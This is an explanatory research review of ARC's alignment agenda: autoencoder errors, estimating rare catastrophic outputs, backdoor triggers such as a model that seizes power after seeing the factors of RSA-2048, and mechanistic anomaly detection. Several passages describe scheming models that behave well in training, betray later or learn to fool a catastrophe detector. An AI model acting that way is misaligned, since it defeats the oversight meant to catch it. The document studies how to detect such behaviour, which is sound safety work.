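In early 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether an autoencoder's errors, the parts of the activations it fails to reconstruct, act like random noise in GPT-2 small. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's approximation changed the model's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the errors "pathological".

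Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a purely random direction was not a fair comparison. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the test using the difference between two random activations as the direction, where the random activations had the same means and covariances as real ones. Most of the gap disappeared. In one middle layer the two kinds of error had nearly the same effect, though the results varied considerably between layers.

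This result is better for heuristic explanations than Gurnee's. Gaussian noise has roughly the right average effect on the predictions once the covariances are included, though noise of equal size in every direction was the wrong default. Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that the average may leave out a lot.

Small disturbances to a real activation barely change GPT-2's output, so each real activation sits on a kind of plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no such plateaus around artificial activations built from autoencoder features, even though these copied some of the statistical and geometric properties of real ones. Real activations therefore have some further joint structure that simple statistics miss.

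In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well they could predict a sparse autoencoder's error from the activation itself. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of three language models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama 3.1. They fitted linear formulas to 150,000 of them and tested the formulas on the rest. The formulas predicted about half of the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. The same approach predicted the size of the error much better, accounting for 70% to 95% of its variation in most layers.

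The first of these figures is weaker evidence of structure than it looks. The error is part of the activation, so even pure noise would be partly predictable from the activation. For instance, if independent noise made up a fifth of the variance in every direction, the best linear formula would predict a fifth of the noise's variance.

The figure for size is much harder to reconcile with noise. If the error were Gaussian noise independent of the features, its squared length would be uncorrelated with every linear function of the activation, so the formula would predict none of it. The formula predicts 70% or more, which rules that out. The errors also depend on the text in a consistent way, since larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same words as smaller ones.

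Engels and colleagues then looked at the part of the error that their linear formula could not predict. In the middle layers, this part stayed about the same size as the autoencoders grew, if the number of features used per activation was held fixed. A better method of choosing which features to use hardly reduced it.

They also trained new autoencoders on the two parts of the error separately. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, but they suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that a larger autoencoder would learn. The unpredictable part still affects the model's output, since each part of the error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

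### Later work on the error

Some of the predictable error may come from how autoencoders use their limited list of features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B with ones trained only on clinical text. The specialized autoencoders left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. This suggests that the general ones had omitted structure they could have represented. The remaining error is not necessarily random, since a linear formula can miss many kinds of structure.

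Another suspicion was that the persistent part of the error is dense, involving many directions at once on most inputs, as Gaussian noise would. Autoencoders learn some features that are active unusually often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun et al., 2025) found that many of these have a function, although they might look like by-products of training. For example, some track position in the text, some reflect parts of speech, and some regulate how spread out the model's predictions are. Dense activity alone is therefore a poor reason to treat something as noise.

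A more direct test is to remove the error and measure how the model's performance changes. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* (2025), a preliminary study from an AI Safety Camp project, did this for Gemma 2 2B. The model had to continue phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate" with a verb that agrees with "girls". The researchers scaled the scores so that the intact model gets 1 and the model with every component fixed at its average value gets 0.

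Replacing the errors at the last word with their averages in all but the last two layers reduced the score to 0.13, whereas doing the same in only a few neighbouring early layers had left it between 0.8 and 1. Errors that seemed fairly unimportant in small groups were therefore essential together, and a long tail is dangerous to ignore when its contributions combine in this way.

Much of the influence of the errors nevertheless seems to pass through a small number of features that the autoencoders had already found. When the researchers restored the original values of about 25 autoencoder features in each of layers 18 and 19, with the errors still removed, the score rose to between 0.75 and 0.85.

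The researchers could not tell what the errors contain. They favoured the idea that the errors hold intermediate steps of a calculation spread over several layers, but the errors could also hold ordinary features that the autoencoders missed. A reader suggested that removing the errors disrupts later layers by giving them inputs unlike any in training. That could explain some of the damage, but it doesn't easily explain why inserting the errors from a sentence with a singular subject instead of a plural one pushed the model towards the singular verb form. The errors must carry some information about the subject to have that effect.

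### Which default the evidence rules out

These studies refute the default assumption that whatever an autoencoder leaves out is independent noise. They also count against the first of ARC's four premises, that most small contributions have no joint structure that affects the behaviour. They are only limited evidence against that premise, because an autoencoder's error reflects the autoencoder's shortcomings as well as the workings of the network. In the agreement task, though, the structure in the error clearly affected the model's behaviour.

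The evidence still allows for presuming independence by default and revising that presumption when someone identifies structure. ARC never proposed treating everything an autoencoder misses as noise. In principle, an explanation could add the covariances that Lee and Heimersheim used, a rule for how large the error is on different inputs, and whatever calculation leads to the features in layers 18 and 19. It would then presume independence only for what was left. But the researchers measured all of these by running the models, so ARC would still have to find a way to derive them from the weights.

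A residual that stayed structured however many facts people added would count against the revised default. The closest example so far is the error that persisted as Engels and colleagues made their autoencoders larger. But a larger autoencoder can only add more features of the same kind, whereas a heuristic explanation can use any kind of structure. The persistent error is therefore better evidence against lists of features than against heuristic explanations.

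A shrinking residual would not prove that the explanation was getting closer to the truth, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Three accounted for about 67% of the variance, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good, but found almost none of the features, and one of these three found only 3. The fourth design, which strictly limits how many features it can use at once, found 99.9% of the features.

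That was the easy case, in which every feature was equally common. When some features were rarer than others, the best design found 43% of them and the other three found between 7% and 9%. Reducing the error favoured the most frequent features because they contribute most to the average.

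## Rare dangerous behaviour in the unexplained part

A rare feature adds little to an autoencoder's average error, so training tends to leave it out. Any explanation judged by an average can miss rare behaviours for the same reason. If a network does something catastrophic with probability p on each input, that changes its accuracy, or any other average of values between 0 and 1, by at most p. An estimate of the average that may be off by ε therefore can't help detect behaviours rarer than ε. ARC's estimate for the model that picks the largest number was off by only 0.00002, but a failure on one input in 50,000 would change the average by no more than that.

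Such a failure can still make a network unsafe to use. If a model answers a billion requests a day, a failure with a probability of one in a million per request would happen about 1,000 times a day. At one in a billion it would happen about once a day, and at one in a trillion about once every three years. Testing can't rule out failures this rare. If 10,000 test inputs produce no catastrophe, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 3,300.

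### One exception in a million inputs

Surprise accounting also gives rare behaviour little weight. Suppose a network behaves well on 999,999 of a million inputs and catastrophically on the other one, and the explanation includes only the failure rate of one in a million. The failure then carries log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits of surprise. The good outputs add another 1.4 bits in total, at about 0.0000014 bits each. Leaving the exception unexplained therefore adds about 21 bits of surprise.

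Now suppose three particular words in a row trigger the failure. Naming three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 47 bits, and describing what the network does when it reads them takes more. Including this mechanism can remove at most 21 bits of surprise, so the explanation with the lowest total leaves it out. That explanation would still include the slight tendency from the earlier table, which took only 10 bits to describe and saved 100 bits over a million inputs.

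More inputs help if the failure keeps happening. With ten failures in 10 million inputs, leaving them unexplained adds about 214 bits of surprise, so the mechanism is worth including. But if the trigger never appears in the inputs used for scoring, describing it doesn't reduce the surprise. This is true however harmful the failure is, because surprise depends only on how improbable an output is. An example would be a model that behaves well until it sees a signal that was never in its training data.

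### Three conditions and a shared trigger

The presumption of independence can be wrong by a much larger factor for rare events than for averages. In an example from ARC where the presumption works well, an alarm goes off only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If researchers can see from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the probabilities and get 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas measuring the alarm's probability directly would take about 10¹⁸.

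Suppose instead that the researchers only presume independence, and that the network also has a shared trigger. The trigger occurs with probability 10⁻⁹ and makes all three conditions hold at once.

| | Conditions independent | With the shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each condition | 1.000 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Probability of any two together | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ |
| Probability of all three (the alarm) | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
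| Alarms at a billion requests a day | one in 2.7 million years | one a day |

The trigger makes each condition only 0.1% more likely but makes the alarm a billion times more likely. Measuring a condition's one-in-a-million probability to within 0.1% takes about a trillion samples. Even an exact measurement would help only if the researchers knew what the probability would be without the trigger. Looking at pairs of conditions is easier, but the correlation between any two is only 0.001, and they occur together only about once in a billion samples.

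The possible errors are also lopsided. Given the three separate probabilities, the alarm's true probability could be anything from zero to one in a million. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ could therefore be too low by a factor of up to a trillion, but it can be too high by at most 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to notice.

One short fact about the network, that a single trigger sets off all three conditions, would correct the estimate. ARC would look for that fact in the weights, so the trigger's rarity would not necessarily hide it. But new facts could overturn the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸, and anyone deciding whether to use the network has to allow for a trigger that the search missed. If there is one chance in a thousand that the search missed a trigger like this one, the probability of an alarm is about 10⁻¹², a million times the estimate, so the risk depends almost entirely on how reliable the search was.

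The shared cause can also lie outside the network. In *Low probability estimation*, a post with the same title as Hilton's talk, Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts, so presuming independence gives a probability of (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones, and the model's weights need not reflect that correlation.

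According to Matolcsi, ARC holds that an estimate needs to include such a correlation only if the model has learned it. He finds this reasonable, but expects that most models contain no information about how often something will set off their odd behaviour. If so, the estimates would be of little use for predicting that behaviour.

### Making the rare event the target

ARC doesn't plan to rely on surprise accounting alone for rare events. ARC's post on the subject suggested looking for an explanation of a network's average loss, but that would be only a first stage. A second stage would adjust the explanation using an objective that concentrates on the rare cases. For events too rare to sample, ARC was also considering objectives other than surprise accounting.

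A more developed proposal uses a catastrophe detector, a program that examines a model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC suggests building one from many copies of a language model that carefully investigate whether an output is suspicious. Such a detector might be far too slow to run on every output once the model is in use.

ARC then treats the model and the detector as one long calculation that takes an input and returns 0 or 1. The average result is the probability of catastrophe:

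probability of catastrophe = E[C(M(x))]

where x is a random input, M is the model and C is the detector. The dangerous behaviour is no longer a tiny part of an average over everything the model does, because this average measures nothing else. An explanation of why the detector stays silent can ignore any structure that never affects the detector, which should also make capacity allocation easier.

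Low probability estimation is the problem of calculating this average when it is too small to estimate by sampling. ARC wants to use the result for training. One procedure would search for a distribution of inputs on which the estimate is high, while another would adjust the model to lower it. Ordinary adversarial training is similar, but it has to find actual inputs on which the model misbehaves. With a good enough estimate, training could make a behaviour less likely even if nobody had ever seen it.

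### Rare outputs of small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several ways of doing this on transformers with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model ranks one particular token (a word or word fragment) as the most likely to come next. They drew inputs at random from eight distributions, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code ending in a colon.

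To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling with that budget almost never produces the target token.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which the target is much more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the target appears on one input in 100 million. A search finds a group of inputs on which it appears one time in ten, and the new distribution makes each of these inputs 10 million times as common. Each appearance then counts as one ten-millionth, so the average is 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸, the true rate. Wu and Hilton built two versions. One changes the probability of each input token separately, while the other changes whole inputs one token at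 a time and can therefore find combinations of tokens that matter.

Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of the target without finding an input that produces it. The main version records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

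Both kinds of importance sampling were more accurate than recombining activations, which was more accurate than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely more accurate than always guessing the same well-chosen number, and that constant guess is roughly as accurate as naive sampling at these probabilities. Presuming independence therefore gave useful probability estimates for events too rare for naive sampling, but searching for examples worked better.

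Wu and Hilton still prefer methods that don't search for inputs. They give the theoretical example of a model that outputs a 256-bit cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero, whereas treating the hash as random gives the right answer, about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A deceptive model could likewise respond to a trigger that is practically impossible to find. Importance sampling also adds little as a training method, because training on the inputs it finds is essentially ordinary adversarial training.

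They suggest testing for deception with a distribution that gives some probability, however small, to every input the model might meet in use. The definition of catastrophe would then have to be so strict that the model couldn't meet it by accident. Their experiments were much simpler than this. Each input token was independent of the others, and the behaviours they studied were single output tokens, which a simple filter could block. The behaviours people worry about usually involve long outputs or actions.

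### When overestimates are safer

The ranking of the methods depends partly on how one scores errors. If p is the true probability and q is the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4, and one ten times too low gets 6.7. For estimates a thousand times too high or too low, the penalties are about 6 and 992. The heavier penalty for low estimates suits a safety test, where missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm. But an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a formula they had fitted using the true probabilities.

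Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They designed a penalty that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. They then repeated the tests on the same models and distributions without adjusting the estimates. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. Recombining activations avoided zeros but usually gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu explain that the two parts of each activation are uncorrelated but not independent, because a few extreme values dominate real activations.

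Their own method reaches the rare event in stages. For example, a probability of one in a million can be split into six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target, copies them and changes the copies slightly. It then measures what share of them pass the next threshold.

When overestimates and underestimates carried similar penalties, the new method beat recombining activations on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, recombining did better because it mostly overestimated. The new method also relies on the presumption of independence, since it treats the coordinates of an activation as independent, though it gives extreme values more probability than a bell curve would. Parulekar and Liu attribute some of its worst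 underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

Presuming independence tended to overestimate the risk for the tokens in these tests, but it underestimates the risk by a factor of a billion in the shared-trigger example. Nobody had trained these small models to hide anything, so the tests give little reason to expect that the method would overestimate the risk from a model that was hiding something. Both activation methods also start from samples, so neither is mechanistic in ARC's sense.

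### Rare outputs of random networks

Wu and colleagues tested a mechanistic method on the random networks described earlier, with a width of 256 and four hidden layers. They replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if a neuron's weighted sum is above 3 and 0 otherwise. Each neuron's average output is then the probability that its weighted sum exceeds 3, which is very small for many neurons.

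Cumulant propagation up to the third order took about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs can't measure probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower, or about 2 in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%. Sampling would have an error of about 1,000%, because its estimate is usually zero and is far too high whenever the event does occur in the sample. Always guessing zero would do better, with an error of 100%. Sampling would need about 6 million runs, more than a thousand times as many, to bring its error down to 30%.

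Third-order cumulants matter much more here than they do for averages. In the earlier one-layer example, a skewness of 0.1 changed a neuron's average output by only 0.4%. Take a neuron whose threshold is 4.5 standard deviations above its mean. With a bell curve, it would exceed the threshold 3.4 times in a million. To a first approximation, skewness multiplies this by

1 + (skewness/6) × (z² − 1) × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z))

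where z is 4.5 and φ and Φ describe the standard bell curve as before. A skewness of only 0.05 raises the probability by about 75%. A departure from the bell curve that is small enough to leave out of an average can therefore nearly double the estimate of a rare event.

In the experiment, Wu and colleagues also measured the first three cumulants by sampling and extrapolated from those. This was more accurate than fitting a bell curve, so the third cumulant was useful. But it was less accurate than cumulant propagation, so calculating the third cumulant from the weights worked better than measuring it on samples.

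Cumulant propagation outperformed the alternatives until the probabilities fell to about 2 in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times below the limit of sampling. At small enough probabilities, none of the methods did significantly better than guessing zero. The networks were shallow and random, with no learned structure and no deliberately hidden trigger. Even in these networks, the method could not usefully estimate a probability of one in a trillion, at least with third-order cumulants at the width tested.

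The method would still be valuable if it extended to trained networks. Wu and colleagues give the example of a dangerous event that is very rare but has a very high loss. Ordinary training might never sample the event and would then do nothing to prevent it. Training on an estimate of the average loss would take the event into account, provided the estimate was accurate once the network was no longer random.

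### Estimates too small to train on

Matolcsi objects in *Low probability estimation* that some dangers would be hard to train away even with a perfect estimate. In one of Christiano's old examples, a model behaves well until someone publishes the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has yet factored. When the model sees the factors, it tries to seize power. It can recognize the right answer by multiplying the factors together.

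A random guess at one of the factors would be right less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries, so any ordinary distribution of prompts gives the trigger an astronomically small probability. Suppose ordinary mishaps have a probability of one in a billion under the same distribution, and the estimator is accurate to within 1% of that probability. Its error can then be as large as 10⁻¹¹, at least 10²⁸⁹ times the trigger's whole contribution. Matolcsi describes the signal as "lost in the noise". Lowering the total estimate would almost certainly leave the model's plan unchanged.

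The ARC post acknowledges this example and concludes that the search must be able to use distributions that nobody can sample from. "Prompts containing the factors of RSA-2048" is a definite distribution, even though nobody can write down a prompt from it. On that distribution, catastrophe would be close to certain, so the estimate would no longer be tiny. A mechanistic estimator might in principle handle such a distribution, since it doesn't need to run the model on any inputs.

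Something would still have to propose that distribution. Matolcsi thinks it would be very hard to describe a set of realistic inputs on which the model is likely to misbehave without being able to identify any particular input that would make it do so. ARC expected to need more sophisticated versions of low probability estimation for such cases, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution. He also worries that training against an unreliable estimate would teach the model to lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

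His biggest doubt is whether accurate estimates are possible for a large model. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random words from a dictionary and asking how likely it is to write at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". The response could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and the answer is the sum of their probabilities, which is again a long tail of small contributions. Estimating only this event's probability lets us ignore everything that doesn't affect it, but there may still be far too many routes to describe one at a time. If ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, the answer also depends on what it finds.

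According to Matolcsi, ARC usually responds that the estimate need not be precise, as long as it reflects the information the model has about the probability. He tried for a year to understand what that meant and still couldn't explain it for the ChatGPT example. The meaning is clearer for a scheming model, which may have its own estimate of how likely the signal for a coup is. But extracting that estimate from a model that conceals it is much the same problem as extracting any other hidden belief, and calculating probabilities over many inputs doesn't obviously help.

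One of ARC's researchers conceded much of this in the discussion of Matolcsi's posts. The three objections that most concerned the researcher were small estimates getting lost in the noise, empirical regularities, and false positives in mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's other planned use for explanations. Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve all three. The researcher gave more importance to a nearer goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks, and regarded these applications partly as a way to test that framework.

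Matolcsi still thinks that training against estimated probabilities is promising, and that experiments with much simpler tools than ARC's could be useful even if the numbers have no exact meaning.

### Recognizing the event when it happens

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the kind of alarm that Neyman proposed, doesn't require estimating how often a trigger will appear. It checks each new input against the usual explanation of the model's good behaviour, so that people can stop the model before it acts. The RSA-2048 model's input would be checked when the factors arrive, so it wouldn't matter that their probability had been 10⁻³⁰⁰.

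ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* set out the idea in 2022. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. The main example is again the diamond in a vault. Researchers train a model on cases where the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and find an explanation for why the model predicts those images. In a physically detailed model, the explanation might be that the cameras receive light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but this explanation no longer applies.

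ARC hopes that when a deceptive model turns against its users, its answers will differ in their cause, because the model will have changed its decision to answer honestly. During training, that decision stays fixed, and the answers vary because the model's beliefs about the world vary. ARC proposes testing detection methods on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has deliberately trained into a network. It expects that recognizing a trigger when it appears will be far easier than finding it in advance by inspecting the network.

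To decide which reasons count as usual, ARC picks a small number ε that is larger than the share of training cases that anything bad, such as camera tampering, could have caused. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the good behaviour in training might be the complete set of good reasons. For a new input, ARC looks for whichever of these sets explains the input least well. If that set fails to explain it, ARC treats the input as an anomaly.

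Suppose ε is 0.1%, so an explanation may leave up to 0.1% of training cases unexplained. The diamond appears safe for reason A in 60% of those cases, reason B in 39.95% and reason C in 0.05%. A and B together explain 99.95%, so the explanation can omit C, and C might be tampering. An input that depends on C would therefore set off the alarm, but an input that depends on B would not, because omitting B would leave at least 39.95% of training cases unexplained.

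### False alarms and missed ones

This test works poorly when there is a long tail of good reasons. In the invented network described at the beginning, each of the ten thousand small components supplied 0.002% of the preference for "basketball". If each contribution counts as a separate reason and ε is still 0.1%, any 50 of them might be bad. An ordinary question whose answer depended on those 50 would set off an alarm.

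ARC considers an extreme case where a billion equally important factors produce the behaviour and ε is one in a billion. It regards such false alarms as mild. One remedy is to make ε smaller, but that requires more certainty that the training cases contain no tampering. The other is to have the AI choose plans that succeed for the usual mixture of reasons.

New situations are harder for the detector to judge. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a clever defence against a robber is also an unusual reason for the diamond to appear safe, so the detector might treat it like tampering. ARC suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is really there, its presence explains both readings, whereas readings faked by tampering with both sensors have no such shared explanation.

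Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, imagines an AI that defends the diamond against a swarm of tiny robots by building a swarm of its own. He doubts that any method could flag tampering without flagging this defence too. His colleagues expected false alarms only in outlandish cases, but he suspected that a new type of drill might cause one. He adds that the disagreement may not mean much, since nobody had a working algorithm.

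ARC's later proposal relies on tampering being fragile. If you remove half of the steps of a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera may show the diamond and another an empty vault. Removing half of an honest plan may lose the diamond, but the cameras should still agree. Matolcsi likes the idea but points out that it fails if the robber does the tampering. If an honest AI's plan is to protect every camera, removing half of the steps would leave half of the cameras unprotected. The cameras would then disagree, and the AI would appear to have tampered with them.

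He also worries about the opposite error, missing a real betrayal. A scheming model may always do whatever is most useful for gaining power, which means behaving well during training and betraying later. In a broad sense, it acts for its usual reason both times. A narrower definition of "usual" might catch the betrayal but would also produce more false alarms on harmless inputs.

ARC also studied an easier case, in which a slow, trusted model solves the same tasks as a fast, untrusted one. An anomaly is then an answer on which the two would disagree, and the challenge is to detect it without running the slow model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi is pessimistic even about this case. A fast chess network and an exhaustive search of all possible moves often choose the same move, but he can't see how anyone would match up the steps of the two computations.

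By 2026, mechanistic anomaly detection was "mostly on the back burner" at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer writes in the center's research overview. Nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Winer could not explain how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, though many colleagues remained optimistic. The overview lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan, whose central parts are estimating the probability of catastrophe and training against that estimate.

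But ARC had intended anomaly detection to protect the catastrophe detector. A model smarter than the detector might learn to make a catastrophic output look harmless. ARC therefore planned to penalize the model during training both when the detector fired and when an unusual reason kept it from firing. An accurate estimate of E[C(M(x))] alone measures only the detector's firing rate, which would also be low for a model that had learned to fool it.

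## Whether openness to revision only moves the long tail

In the shared-trigger example, one missing fact made an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ too low by a factor of a billion. Heuristic explanations are open to revision, so ARC could add that fact as soon as someone found it. But anyone who had to decide before then whether to use the network would have only the uncorrected estimate.

This leads to an objection that one could call the relocation argument. On this view, a heuristic explanation need not list every small effect in a network, but its estimate deserves trust only if no unlisted structure would overturn it. Becoming confident of that takes a search, and the search has to cover more possibilities than the list did, because structure lies in combinations of effects. The invented network has ten thousand small components, which can form 2 to the power 10,000 different groups, and any of these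 might switch on together at some phrase. If the objection is right, the long tail has only moved from the list to the search, which has no clear end.

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers whether ARC might just be "playing a shell game to move around the main difficulty" by hiding all the difficulty of alignment in the task of finding explanations. Its main answer is that a formal definition of an explanation would turn a philosophical problem into a well-posed search problem. That would be progress even if the search proved intractable, but it leaves open whether the long tail would return as computation needed for the search.

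The long tail could also return as very long advice, or as a search with no rule for when to stop. ARC has a precise conjecture about the length of the advice and a less certain one about how hard it is to find, but no accepted rule for stopping the search.

### The length of the advice

ARC expects short advice because of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle. It holds that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were threes, for example, Gowers would expect someone to be able to explain why, even without a proof.

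The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which map different inputs to different outputs. The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The probability of getting none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has this property, and the whole explanation is that it turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

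ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and some advice as input. For every circuit with the property, some advice of length polynomial in the circuit's size would make the program accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice would make it accept.

If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, this equality means that whenever a search problem has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none, which most complexity theorists doubt. ARC gives up on proof by requiring only 99%, so the program may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. Short advice is plausible only because these errors are allowed.

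This limits what the conjecture could do for safety. Suppose the property were "no trigger leads to a catastrophe". The program would have to accept every safe circuit and reject nearly all random ones, but the conjecture doesn't require it to reject a circuit that someone built to be safe on every input except one. ARC also expects the program to wrongly accept some circuits. A circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having the conjecture's actual property. The program has to accept all such circuits that have it, so ARC thinks pointing out the unchanged bits must be enough for acceptance.

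ARC tried several settings before this one. Its first version for circuits covered ordinary circuits that always output 1, but a program could check those without advice by running a few inputs. Hilton describes a similar principle for counting triangles in graphs, which Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended to larger polygons. ARC decided this setting was too simple to be interesting. Glauber De Bona's *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, given one further plausible assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms, though none of this settles whether the conjecture is true.

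In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson proposed random neural networks as a test bed closer to ARC's real target. The conjecture requires random objects whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise the coincidence may not be surprising. They showed that wide random networks have this property if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and its output averages zero when its input follows a bell curve.

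ReLU fails the test because its average output is 0.40, which gives the activations for different inputs a common component. On a scale where identical activations score 1, two unrelated inputs score about 0.32 after a single layer, and the score rises with depth. Subtracting 0.40 from ReLU's output keeps the score near zero.

For trained networks, ARC relies on the matching sampling principle. ARC states it as follows. For each architecture there is one estimator. For any setting of the parameters, there is advice no longer than a fixed multiple of the parameters themselves. Given this advice and any tolerance ε, the estimator takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and

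(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

This is the error that sampling would have with the same number of runs. The estimator must also be mechanistic.

Stated this way, the principle has a loophole, because the advice could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context and a remainder. The estimator has to average over the remainder for a randomly chosen context, and its error only has to be small on average over contexts. A 100-bit context allows about 10³⁰ possible questions, too many for the advice to list the answers.

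The principle covers the worst possible parameters as well as trained ones, and ARC shows that a version for Turing machines (idealized general-purpose computers) would imply the principle for every other architecture. If it is true, no network has a tail that needs advice much longer than the network itself. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read the advice.

Some structure takes more space to describe than the rules that produce it. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that fit in about 200 bits. Small patterns called gliders can form by chance and travel across the grid, so distant cells can be related. Explaining such a relation might require describing a pattern of 250 cells, which takes more space than the rules.

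ARC answers that gliders affect the averages only if the simulation is large enough for them to form often. A search that examines as many random cells as the simulation does would find them about as quickly as they appear. The advice therefore doesn't need to include the explanation, because an estimator can look for it while it runs. This keeps the advice short, but it replaces some of the length with computation, as the relocation argument predicts.

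### The cost of finding it

Good advice is of little use to someone who can't find it, so ARC has a second version of the matching sampling principle, called "train and explain". In this version, every training procedure should have an explaining procedure that takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. The explaining procedure would follow the training run, including its random choices, and add to the advice as training adds structure to the weights. If explaining took as long as training, the total compute time would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

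Suppose training were a blind search that found a network by trying random settings of 175 billion parameters, and that an explanation of some behaviour also fit in 175 billion parameters. A random search for the explanation should then take no longer than the search for the network did. Real training improves a network in small steps, so the argument also requires that each small change to the network need only an equally small change to the explanation. ARC finds it plausible that the argument extends to gradient descent but has not shown that it does.

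ARC adds that failure here would be a problem for other approaches too. Suppose someone had perfect labels for which actions keep people safe and which only tamper with the sensors. If no efficient method can tell the two kinds of action apart inside the model, the labels would not be enough to train a reliable detector. The post on explaining model behaviours gives neither a strong argument that such a method always exists nor a convincing counterexample. This makes the difficulty more general, but it doesn't make the search any easier.

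The plan depends on watching training because a network's structure may not be visible in its finished weights. The program scrambling that Winer described, which cryptographers call indistinguishability obfuscation, hides how a program reaches its answers, and an explanation of why a network behaves well needs to identify exactly that. So the network could have a short explanation that nobody could find from the weights alone in a reasonable time.

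No one has shown that gradient descent produces weights like this. But the Alignment Research Center wants methods that work in the worst case, and it thinks that reliably probing a model requires monitoring its training.

Training can also affect a network's behavior in ways that can't be seen in its weights. Suppose a training procedure generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average will be almost five standard deviations above normal because the network was the best of a million, and no pattern in the weights accounts for it. An explainer that watched the selection can record this in the advice, but one that sees only the final network will find an unexplained coincidence.

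This makes the plan hard to apply to networks that already exist. In a footnote to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi imagines a laboratory that no longer trains models from scratch and only trains an old base model further. He thinks ARC's position is that this could be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the laboratory to start again, which would require a whole new training run as well as the explanation.

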